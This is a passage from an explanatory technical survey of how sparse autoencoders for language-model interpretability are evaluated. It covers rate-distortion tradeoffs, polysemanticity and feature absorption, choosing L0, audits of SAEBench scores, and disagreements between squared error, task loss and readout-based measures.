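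Gross and colleagues tested it on 151 one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. In the table, the rate is the number of computing operations in a proof, and the distortion is the gap between the guaranteed and true accuracy. The true accuracy averaged 99.92%.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
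|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's three paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the fuller explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Approximate the direct path, with a crude error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The last guarantee covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million possible inputs, though the network gets nearly all of them right.

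The bound on sums shows how understanding a network can tighten a guarantee without lengthening the proof. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst value of each part separately uses 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so it can only guarantee a total of at least −10. Gross and colleagues move the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the worst case. In the table, this doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

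Errors without a known structure are harder to handle. The matrix that controls attention between tokens has a largest singular value about 620 times the next, so it is almost rank one and approximating it directly leaves a small error. But it is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out makes the proof longer. When Gross and colleagues instead approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large for the proof to give a useful guarantee.

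If 100 unexplained terms each randomly shift a score up or down by 0.01, the total shift is typically about 0.1, but a worst-case proof must allow for 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

VPD's adversarial search gives a lower bound on the same worst-case damage, whereas a proof gives an upper bound. After 320 steps, the search on the VPD decomposition had reached a KL divergence of 40, so any upper bound proved for the same allowed removals must be at least 40.

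## Interpretability as a third quantity beside rate and distortion

A short, accurate code can still consist of latents that nobody can interpret. A latent is monosemantic if it represents a single concept and polysemantic if it mixes several. Rate and distortion don't depend directly on which kind of latent a dictionary contains, so Mencattini and colleagues add a third quantity, the degree to which latents mix concepts. As before, calculations without a named source are illustrations.

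### The precedent in image compression

The idea comes from work on images. A compressed photograph can have a low squared error and still look blurry, because the safest guess about a missing detail is an average of the possibilities. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, measure how natural the copies look by comparing their distribution with that of the originals. They extend Shannon's function to

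R(D, P) = the smallest I(X; X̂) over all rules p(x̂|x) whose average distortion is at most D and whose copies have a distribution within P of the originals'

One of their examples is a source that produces a 1 with probability 10% and a 0 otherwise. A receiver that gets no bits can always guess 0 and be wrong 10% of the time, but the copy then contains no 1s. To match the source's distribution without any bits, the receiver has to guess 1 at random 10% of the time, which raises the error rate to 18%.

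For squared error, Blau and Michaeli prove that a perfect match at most doubles the error at any given rate. They also prove, under a mild condition, that a perfect match requires strictly more bits at some level of distortion. They do not show in general that codes can reach R(D, P), but *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) lists a coding theorem among later work.

The analogy with SAEs is loose because perceptual quality depends only on the copies, whereas mixing depends on how the dictionary builds them. In the earlier example with features A and B, a two-latent dictionary and a three-latent dictionary gave identical reconstructions. One latent in the larger dictionary mixed A and B, but comparing reconstructions with activations could not reveal this.

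### A measure of mixing

Judging whether a latent is mixed requires knowing the true concepts. Mencattini and colleagues therefore assume that each activation is a plain sum of concept directions,

x = Σ cᵢ vᵢ

where vᵢ is the direction of concept i, and cᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. There is no noise, and a concept always has the same strength. For a dictionary with m latents, they define polysemanticity as

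P = (1/m) × the sum over latents of (1 − the largest squared cosine between the latent's direction and any concept's direction)

A latent that points exactly along one concept adds nothing to the sum. If the concepts are perpendicular, an equal mixture of two adds 1/2 and an equal mixture of three adds 2/3. Every latent counts equally, however often it is active. A dictionary whose latents all point along the same concept has a P of 0, even though it misses every other concept. The paper defines P this way to measure mixing separately from the dictionary's overall quality.

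The counterpart of Blau and Michaeli's function is

R*(D, P) = the smallest L0 of any SAE in a given class whose mean squared error is at most D and whose polysemanticity is at most P

The paper's most general theorem is that a stricter limit on P never lowers R*. This is because every SAE that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one, so the smallest L0 under the looser limit can't be higher than under the stricter one. The same argument applies to the lowest error at a given L0.

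This proof makes no assumptions about the data, but it would work equally well if P measured a property unrelated to interpretability. It also allows the price of monosemanticity to be zero. If no two concepts ever occur together and each has its own latent, the monosemantic SAE has no error and uses one latent whenever a concept is present, which no SAE without offsets could improve on. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that the price can be zero, although they also write that tightening monosemanticity is "never a free lunch". For images, Blau and Michaeli prove the stronger result that the price is positive somewhere.

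### Why merging concepts can pay

To find the size of the price, Mencattini and colleagues add assumptions. The concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the SAE has no offsets, and each latent either contains a concept in full or not at all. For a monosemantic dictionary that never reports an absent concept or reports one twice, it follows that

D + R = the average number of concepts present

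Reproducing a concept with its own latent adds 1 to L0, while omitting it adds 1 to the squared error, so L0 and error trade one for one. The frontier is a staircase because a dictionary with fewer latents than concepts has only a limited number of ways to omit some of them. A mixed latent can improve on the one-for-one tradeoff by reproducing two concepts while adding only 1 to L0.

The paper works out the case of three concepts, i, j and k, and a dictionary of two latents that can both be active at once. Suppose i is the rarest concept, so that the best monosemantic dictionary has latents for j and k. An alternative is to merge i and j into one latent, active only when both are present, and keep a latent for k. This merged dictionary has a lower error if

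p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk

where each p is the probability that exactly those concepts are present. The table gives an illustration.

| Concepts present | Share of tokens | Error with latents for j and k | Error with latents for i + j and k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| i | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| j | 8% | 0 | 1 |
| k | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| i and j | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| i and k | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| j and k | 2% | 0 | 1 |
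| All three | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The condition holds because 0.20 + 0.05 is more than 0.08 + 0.02. Merging halves the error and lowers L0 from 0.73 to 0.63. The monosemantic dictionary satisfies the law, since its error of 0.30 plus its L0 of 0.73 equals the average of 1.03 concepts per token. The merged dictionary's total is only 0.78, and its P is 1/4. Anyone choosing by L0 and squared error would pick the merged dictionary, even though one of its two latents can't distinguish i from j.

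The left side of the condition is the share of tokens with both i and j, and the right side is the share with j but not i. Merging is therefore worthwhile when i is present on more than half of the tokens that contain j. In the table, i is present on 71% of them.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated, and they give a case of merging with no correlation. By the condition above, however, two uncorrelated concepts would merge only if i were present on more than half of all tokens, which is hardly sparse. Rare concepts need a strong correlation to reach the threshold, and even that may not be enough. For example, if i is present on 5% of all tokens and 40% of those with j, the two are closely related, but they don't meet the condition.

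### Outside the simplest case

The paper also reports experiments with SAEs trained on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, too few for all the concepts to be mutually perpendicular. On average, about 0.6 concepts were present per sample. The experiments covered one to eight active latents, mixing penalties with weights from 0 to 100, and seven random seeds. Less mixing went with higher error at a given number of active latents, and with more active latents at a given error. The frontier for unmixed dictionaries was again a staircase, so the pattern doesn't depend on concepts being perpendicular. But a trained SAE shows only that a certain combination of rate, error and mixing is attainable, so some of the measured increase in error and active latents could reflect the difficulty of training with the additional penalty.

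The effect of monosemanticity on the rate also depends on whether the rate is measured by L0 or in bits. When features A and B were independent, a latent for their combination lowered L0 but made the message longer. Monosemanticity therefore raised the rate in bits only when A and B occurred together often enough.

This complicates the paper's conclusion that reducing mixing without raising rate or distortion requires changing the training data rather than the architecture or the optimiser. The paper assumes L0 as the measure of rate, but a different measure can change which dictionary is optimal for the same data.

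### Absorption

Mixing is particularly hard to avoid when one concept implies another. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also a word that starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that SAEs tend to add the S direction to the latent for "short" and then leave the "starts with S" latent off for that word. They call this feature absorption. One latent is active instead of two and the reconstruction stays the same, but the "starts with S" latent now has an exception that you wouldn't expect from its apparent meaning.

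They reproduced the effect with four perpendicular features, one present on 25% of samples and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. When one rare feature occurred only with the common one, the rare feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction.

In this example, the ideal dictionary uses an average of 0.30 latents for the two related features, and the absorbed one uses 0.25. Counting bits instead still favors absorption if the sender codes each latent separately, because the ideal dictionary then takes 1.098 bits and the absorbed one 1.008. A code that includes the rare feature's state only when the common feature is present would take 0.992 bits and keep both features intact. The hierarchical code described earlier for animals and birds has this form, but a standard SAE does not use it.

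A better optimiser would not solve the problem either. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under squared error and an L1 penalty. These conditions imply that no latent can activate only when another is active, so an optimal dictionary cannot have separate latents for "starts with S" and "short". The analysis assumes an ideal encoder, so it describes what the training objective favours rather than the mistakes of a particular SAE. Independent sparse features satisfy the conditions, which agrees with the toy experiment.

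The clearest real case Chanin and colleagues describe is in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most tokens that start with S, but on "short" a latent specific to that word was active instead. Switching off the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Once the researchers removed the S direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the model was using the absorbed direction to name the letter.

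They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it became more common as L0 fell and as the dictionary widened. A wider dictionary can represent concepts that a narrow one would merge or omit, but it also has room for more specific latents that absorb general ones. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if one latent has a much larger effect than all the others and the general latents are completely inactive. The test also relies on thresholds they chose by inspection, and it does not work in the later layers, where the model has already moved the first-letter information to another token.

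### The wrong number of active latents

Even without hierarchies, an SAE can learn the wrong directions because its L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial activations with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the true features. With an L0 of 5, it mixed correlated features and reached a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0.

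A researcher relying on a plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. The starting point of training does not explain this result. In a smaller example with an average of two features present, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started from the correct dictionary and trained with an L0 of 1.8, and the latents still moved away from the true directions. They prove that when L0 is below the true number, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas every latent was affected at 5.

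Unlike the three-concept model, these experiments found mixing even when correlations were small. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for j but none for i, and i is present on 30% of tokens with j and 10% of the others. If a latent must contain all of i or none of it, adding i to the latent for j increases the error. A standard SAE can add any multiple of i's direction to that latent, and it also has an offset. The error is lowest with an offset of 0.1 along i's direction and a multiple of 0.2 (0.3 − 0.1). With an offset, the best multiple is zero only if the concepts are uncorrelated, and it is negative if they tend to exclude each other.

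Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also observed such negative components. In their example, a latent for French poetry contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two seldom appear together. Small components like this would barely change P, since a multiple of 0.2 adds about 0.04 to a latent's score, compared with 1/2 for an equal mixture. However, a latent could contain many of them.

Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in their toy model. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that use only a few latents also performed best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso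 conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

The evidence for a particular L0 is weaker than the evidence for the mechanism. On one layer of Gemma, the similarity stayed low over a wide range of L0, and the paper recommends the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. Chanin and colleagues had earlier found that latents for first letters in public Gemma SAEs were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. The two papers used different SAEs and tasks, and the earlier paper warns against inferring an optimal L0 from its result. A single best L0 may not exist, because the same value can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

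These results matter for any rule that selects the shortest code within an error tolerance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that Ayonrinde and colleagues' rule can't determine L0 for a dictionary of a given width, because it compares only SAEs with nearly the same error. At a given width, the tolerance effectively sets L0, and with a loose tolerance the rule would select an L0 low enough to cause mixing.

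### Auditing measures of interpretability

P can't be computed for real activations because the true concepts are unknown. Researchers instead use substitutes such as the scores in *SAEBench*, and Mencattini and colleagues propose a test for them. They compare pairs of SAEs in which one is no worse than the other on either number of active latents or error, and is better on at least one. If a score tracked P, they argue, that SAE should score as more mixed. They count how often a score gives the opposite order, which a random score would do half the time.

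The table shows their results for some of the scores on SAEs trained on Gemma activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes several of these tests in more detail.

| Score | What it tests | Opposite order, TopK SAEs | Opposite order, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when it is active | 89% | 99% |
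| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off a few latents removes a bias from a classifier | 61% | 86% |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | 53% | 86% |
| Absorption | How often specific latents absorb a general one | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | How many latents share one concept | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to classify text | 35% | 71% |

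Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used score clearly follows the predicted direction, and that automated interpretability, the most expensive score, is the furthest from it. They say a valid score must pass the test, but passing doesn't prove a score valid. They present the audit as evidence of misalignment in current evaluations, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability.

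The test is too strict even as a necessary condition. The theorem compares the best SAEs attainable under different limits, but the audit compares trained SAEs, which may not be the best attainable. In every comparable pair, one SAE is at least as good on both L0 and error and better on one of them, so the other, dominated SAE is not on the ordinary rate-distortion frontier. The theorem gives reason to expect less mixing in the dominated SAE only if it gave up sparsity or accuracy for purer latents. Ordinary training doesn't make that trade, so the dominated SAE may be worse in every respect, including mixing, and then even P, if anyone could compute it, might fail the test.

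The toy model with 11 features present shows how this could happen. The SAE with an L0 of 11 had unmixed latents, and the one with an L0 of 18 did not. If the sparser SAE's error was no higher than the other's, the audit would count the correct ordering as a violation. The difference between the table's two columns is also a reason for caution, since sparse probing does better than chance on one type of SAE and much worse on the other.

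Chanin audited the same benchmark but expected nearly the opposite, that scores should improve as an SAE trains. With the number of active latents fixed, training lowers the error, so by Mencattini and colleagues' test, later versions of an SAE should look more mixed. The scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell during training when measured with 500 latents switched off. Chanin treats this as a clear sign that the scores are faulty, but under Mencattini and colleagues' test the fall counts in the scores' favor.

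Chanin checked some scores using artificial activations with 16,384 known features. When the spurious correlation removal test switched off many latents, its score was negatively correlated with the true quality of the SAEs. Automated interpretability could not be checked this way because it needs real text. Its result in the table is unlikely to be random noise, because repeated runs on one SAE gave scores with a standard deviation of only 0.004 around a mean of 0.839. It is still unclear whether the score is misleading or the SAEs with lower L0 and error really were easier to interpret.

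Sparse probing performs relatively well in both audits, at least for TopK SAEs. Chanin found that a version with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable score tested, but even that version could not easily distinguish variants of the same design. In a comparison of four closely related SAEs, each trained with three random seeds, only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants better than chance, and four of those seven assess reconstruction rather than interpretability.

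## Whether the measures rank decompositions differently

The measures can rank the same decompositions in opposite orders, even when every code has the same length. In published comparisons, squared error and output loss usually rank closely related SAEs the same way, and their rankings differ mostly across different designs or on specific tasks. Calculations without a named source are again illustrations, not published results.

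### Three codes of equal length

The earlier source has variances of 16, 4 and 1 and output weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Decomposition A uses 2 bits for the highest-variance direction, B for the middle one, and C for the lowest-variance one. Two bits divide the error in a direction by 16, and the error in each of the other two directions equals its full variance. The last two columns of the table add the bits for the residual, leaving out the terms that all three decompositions share.

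| Decomposition | Squared error | Task loss | Total bits, residual code fitted to each direction | Total bits, residual code with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (strongest) | 6 | 1.41 | 3 | 3.50 |
| B (middle) | 17.25 | 1.19 | 3 | 5.79 |
| C (weakest) | 20.06 | 0.62 | 3 | 6.11 |

A has the lowest squared error and the highest task loss, and C has the reverse. Only A meets a lossy criterion that allows a squared error of up to 6, however many bits B and C use on their own directions, and only C meets one that allows a task loss of up to 1.

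Under the lossless charge, all three tie if the residual code uses the variance in each direction, because every bit in the sparse code removes one bit from the residual. If the residual code instead assumes equal variances, its length depends only on the total error, so A ranks first again.

The ranking reverses only if the weights are quite unequal. For C to have a lower task loss than A, the output must be more than 16 times as sensitive to the weakest direction as to the strongest, where 16 is the ratio of the two directions' variances. In this example, it is 100 times as sensitive.

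### A direction that is rarely active

The lossless charge does sometimes distinguish between decompositions. Suppose we add a fourth direction that is active on 5% of samples. Its variance is 20 when it is active and 0.01, from background noise alone, when it is not. Its overall variance is about 1, or 5% of the new total.

A Gaussian code with a single variance fits this direction badly, as it does residuals that are larger on some tokens than on others. Suppose the sparse code includes a flag that marks when the direction is active. The flag takes 0.29 bits per sample on average and saves 3.05 bits by letting the residual code switch between the two variances, for a net saving of about 2.8 bits. A, B and C each give no net saving.

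The flag alone doesn't reduce the squared error if positive and negative values are equally likely, because the best guess is then zero whether or not the direction is active. Sending the value as well, with 2 bits whenever the direction is active, brings the average rate to 0.39 bits and reduces the squared error by 0.94. Using those 0.39 bits on the middle direction instead would reduce A's squared error by 1.66.

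Describing the rare direction lowers the task loss only if the output uses that direction. If its weight in the output is 1, the loss falls by 0.94, as much as C achieves with 2 bits, but if the weight is 0, the loss doesn't change.

The lossless charge therefore favors latents that capture structure, squared error favors latents that explain variance, and task loss favors latents that the model uses. The lossless charge favors only structure that the residual code doesn't already capture. A residual code with a sharp peak at zero and long tails would save at least 2.8 bits on the rare direction without any latent. The latent's saving also depends on the noise, since most of it comes from the quiet samples. With a background variance of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the net saving falls to about 1.2 bits.

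### When the measures must agree

If the frontiers of two designs never cross, the one with the lower squared error ranks higher under any tolerance for squared error or any weight on it. It also ranks higher if the error is encoded losslessly in a number of bits that depends only on the total error. The ranking by task loss can still differ, because the design with the lower squared-error curve may not have the lower task-loss curve. In the example, A has the lowest squared error and C has the lowest task loss at every rate above zero.

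A stronger condition also covers the lossless charge. If two decompositions have the same rate, and one leaves no more error than the other in any direction of activation space, including directions between the axes, then that one is at least as good by squared error, by the log-determinant of its residuals, and by weighted error with any fixed weights. If each leaves less error than the other in some direction, weights can be chosen to favour either one.

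This condition holds if the residuals have the same shape and differ only in size. That might happen when changing one setting of an SAE shrinks the error in the same proportion everywhere. It is much less likely for SAEs of different designs.

Squared error and task loss must also agree if the residual is small and the output is equally sensitive to it in every direction and on every token, because the KL divergence is then a constant times the squared error under the Fisher-weighted approximation. The lossless charge agrees as well if the residuals also vary equally in every direction, because the log-determinant then depends only on their total variance.

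Equal sensitivity on every token is a demanding requirement. In the earlier two-token example, an error along the direction that matters increased task loss 25 times as much when the model was undecided as when it was 99% confident. Suppose the model is undecided on half the tokens and 99% confident on the rest. One SAE makes all its errors on the undecided tokens, and another makes errors of the same size and direction on the confident ones. Their residuals have the same covariance, so squared error and a Gaussian residual code score them equally, but the first SAE has 25 times the task loss of the second.

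### Equal error, different readouts

Researchers often fit a linear function, called a readout, to activations to predict a property such as whether a word is a verb. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) asks which readouts still work when an SAE's reconstructions replace the activations.

Let X be a table of n activations, one per row, and let y be a list of n target values. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, predicts K_X y, where

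K_X = X(X′X + nλI)⁻¹X′

and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The same regression fitted afresh to the reconstructions X̂ predicts K_X̂ y. The distortion for this target is the squared difference between the two sets of predictions:

‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖² = y′Ay, where A = (K_X − K_X̂)²

The distortion is thus a matrix, A, which gives a number only for a given target y. If S is the average of yy′ over a family of targets, the average distortion is the trace of SA, the sum of its diagonal entries.

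Deshpande proves that, for any λ above zero, two reconstructions can have the same squared error, L0 and average distortion but differ in which readouts they preserve. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and λ is ½. One SAE stretches the first activation to (1.5, 0), and another stretches the second to (0, 1.5). Both use one latent per activation and have a total squared error of 0.25. For a target that is 1 on the first token and 0 on the second, the distortion is 0.037 for the first SAE and 0 for the second. The two values are swapped if the target is 1 on the second token and 0 on the first.

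The measure also favors strong directions less than squared error does. In a simplified problem where the code can keep only a certain number of directions and all targets count equally, omitting a direction with variance v adds (v/(v + λ))² to the distortion. With λ = 1, the source's three directions, which have variances of 16, 4 and 1, add 0.89, 0.64 and 0.25. The order is unchanged, so the code still keeps the strongest direction first. But the weakest direction would rank above the strongest if the targets that depend on it counted more than 3.5 times as much as those that depend on the strongest, compared with 16 times for a weighted squared error.

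A weighting of this kind worked on artificial data. Deshpande chose a group of weak features to protect and included their targets in the training loss. Across ten random seeds, the median distortion on new combinations of these features was 0.133, compared with 0.176 for SAEs trained only on squared error. The median reconstruction error was no higher.

The experiment on a real network compared three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 small's activations after block 8. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with about 31 active on average. One SAE in each pair was trained on squared error alone. The other, the decoder-preserving SAE, was also trained on readout distortion averaged over random targets. Both started from the same weights and were trained on the same 100 million tokens in the same order. The table shows the range of changes across the three pairs.

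| Measure | Change in the decoder-preserving SAE |
|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.06% to 0.31% lower |
| Readout distortion | 10.6% to 11.4% lower |
| KL divergence on ordinary text | 1.0% to 2.6% lower |
| Accuracy on indirect object identification | 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower |

The members of each pair are nearly tied on squared error and L0, but one preserves noticeably more readouts. Indirect object identification tests whether the model can predict, for example, that "Mary" comes after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". The decoder-preserving SAEs did worse on this test, although they disturbed predictions on ordinary text slightly less. The choice of task can therefore reverse a ranking even when both scores come from the model's output.

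The decoder-preserving SAE gave clearly better readouts for 67% to 69% of 4,096 random targets, and the ordinary SAE gave clearly better ones for 9% to 10%. In every group of held-out tokens, each SAE was better for some targets, so neither met the condition under which all readouts would rank the two SAEs the same way.

Refitting also makes this measure different from task loss. If an SAE rotated every activation by the same angle, a refitted readout would recover everything, and the distortion would be zero. But the model's later layers have fixed weights and could not adjust to the rotated input. Deshpande therefore keeps squared error in the training loss. Raising the weight on readouts eightfold lowered their distortion by about 24% but increased squared error by about 7%.

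These results come from one layer of one small model, and the paper's intervals don't account for variation between trained pairs. In a single pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, classifiers restricted to five latents did slightly worse with the decoder-preserving SAE. Preserving information in the whole reconstruction evidently doesn't concentrate it in a few latents.

### Where published rankings agree

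Squared error and output loss agree best when the SAEs are variants of one design. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents. The squared error then followed a clean power law with both the KL divergence and the increase in cross-entropy, so all three measures ranked the SAEs the same way. This would be expected if a larger dictionary shrinks the residual without changing its shape much.

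Squared error and output loss were less closely related across designs. Both measures ranked TopK SAEs above older methods, but the improvement was larger in output loss than in squared error.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) took 51 existing SAEs for Pythia-160M and fine-tuned each into a new design with nearly the same L0. The new version had lower squared error in 47 cases, the same error in three and higher error in one. Across squared error, cross-entropy increase and loss recovered, it did better in 116 of 153 comparisons, the same in 26 and worse in 11. Subtracting the squared-error results leaves 69 better, 23 the same and 10 worse on the two measures of output loss. Loss recovered is the cross-entropy increase on another scale, so these two aren't separate tests. All the worse results occurred at an L0 of 40 or less, where an SAE has to omit more and the choice of what to omit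 presumably matters more.

Agreement between squared error and output loss doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. When spliced into the model, they closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on cross-entropy and KL divergence, and sometimes beat them. SAEs with completely frozen decoders did modestly worse. In classification with five latents, a common test of interpretability, the frozen SAEs also came within 3% to 8% of trained ones.

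### Where they part

The largest published comparison is *SAEBench*, which scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. For SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and ReLU SAEs. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of these differences nearly disappeared, and only p-anneal and ReLU SAEs remained clearly behind.

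The SAEs ranked differently on other scores. Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once, so that the first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the activation without the rest. They were fifth of seven in loss recovered, but they came first on five of the eight measures at an L0 of 40 to 200, including absorption, sparse probing and the removal of spurious correlations. P-anneal SAEs did better than Gated SAEs on absorption but worse on loss recovered. ReLU SAEs recovered the least loss, but at an L0 above 200 they were the best at classifying text with a single latent.

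Width had a similar effect. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved, but absorption worsened in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Someone choosing a width by output loss would therefore often pick a dictionary with more absorption.

Some disagreement between scores is noise. Chanin compared how much each score varied across four SAEs with how much it fluctuated between training checkpoints. The variation across SAEs was about 14 times the fluctuation for squared error, 10 times for KL divergence, 8 times for cross-entropy and less than twice for automated interpretability. The average rank correlation between scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.44 when the four SAEs differed in design and L0, and 0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka design.

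That low figure is weak evidence that the underlying properties conflict. Among the similar SAEs, even two versions of the same measure, sparse probing with one latent and with ten, had a correlation of −0.4. With four SAEs, a little noise can change the correlation a lot, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking is enough to lower it from 1 to 0.8.

The Matryoshka result is harder to dismiss because it also appears on artificial data with known features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features with realistic correlations and hierarchies. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per setting. Matryoshka SAEs were the best at recovering the true directions and at detecting when features were active, although they explained relatively little of the variance.

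Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to best match what the previous choices left unexplained, showed the opposite pattern. They explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance and recovered features less well, while the other designs explained less variance. When directions overlap more, a flexible encoder can find more combinations of wrong latents that happen to fit. A matching pursuit SAE uses its latents well for compression, and a rule that minimised error at a fixed L0 would select it.

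The experiment doesn't use a language model, so it can't show how task loss would rank these SAEs. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) reports both output loss and probing results for SAEs trained on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Whitening rotates and rescales activations so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Sarawatula and Klindt trained SAEs on the whitened activations, then reversed the whitening to evaluate the reconstructions.

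For TopK SAEs, whitening lowered the explained variance from 0.837 to 0.794 and the cross-entropy score from 0.990 to 0.968, but improved classification with a single latent from 0.754 to 0.809. Squared error and output loss therefore ranked the whitened SAEs lower, while probing ranked them higher. Results for ReLU SAEs were similar, but the comparison is cleaner for TopK SAEs because their number of active latents is fixed.

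In Chanin's repeated runs on one SAE, a difference of 0.035 in single-latent probing was enough to be reliable, and the gain here was 0.055. With ReLU SAEs, Sarawatula and Klindt also report improvements of 54% in spurious correlation removal and 372% in targeted probe perturbation. However, Chanin found both tests too unreliable to recommend, and the 372% improvement started from a score of only 0.021. Neither score changed significantly for TopK SAEs.

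Whitening may not change the distortion measure. The paper describes reversing the whitening before computing the training loss, although it also attributes the results to equal treatment of all directions. The improvement in probing could therefore come from easier optimisation or a different sparsity penalty instead of new weights on the error. If the loss did weight each direction by the inverse of its variance, A, B and C would tie, as they do under the lossless charge, because each removes 15/16 of the variance in one direction.

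These comparisons seldom include code length. *Structuring Sparsity* does include it, and counting bits changed its choice of block size. On artificial data made from known manifolds, its block codes explained 93% to 97% of the variance in each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE.

None of the eight measures in *SAEBench* is a code length, and comparisons at equal L0 favour wide dictionaries. By the loose bound, with 7 bits per value, an active latent takes 19 bits to encode in a dictionary of 4,096 and 23 in one of 65,536. At an L0 of 100, the wider SAE therefore uses 400 more bits per token. At equal bits per token, the narrower SAE would have an L0 of about 121, which could shrink or reverse a small advantage in loss recovered for the wider SAE.
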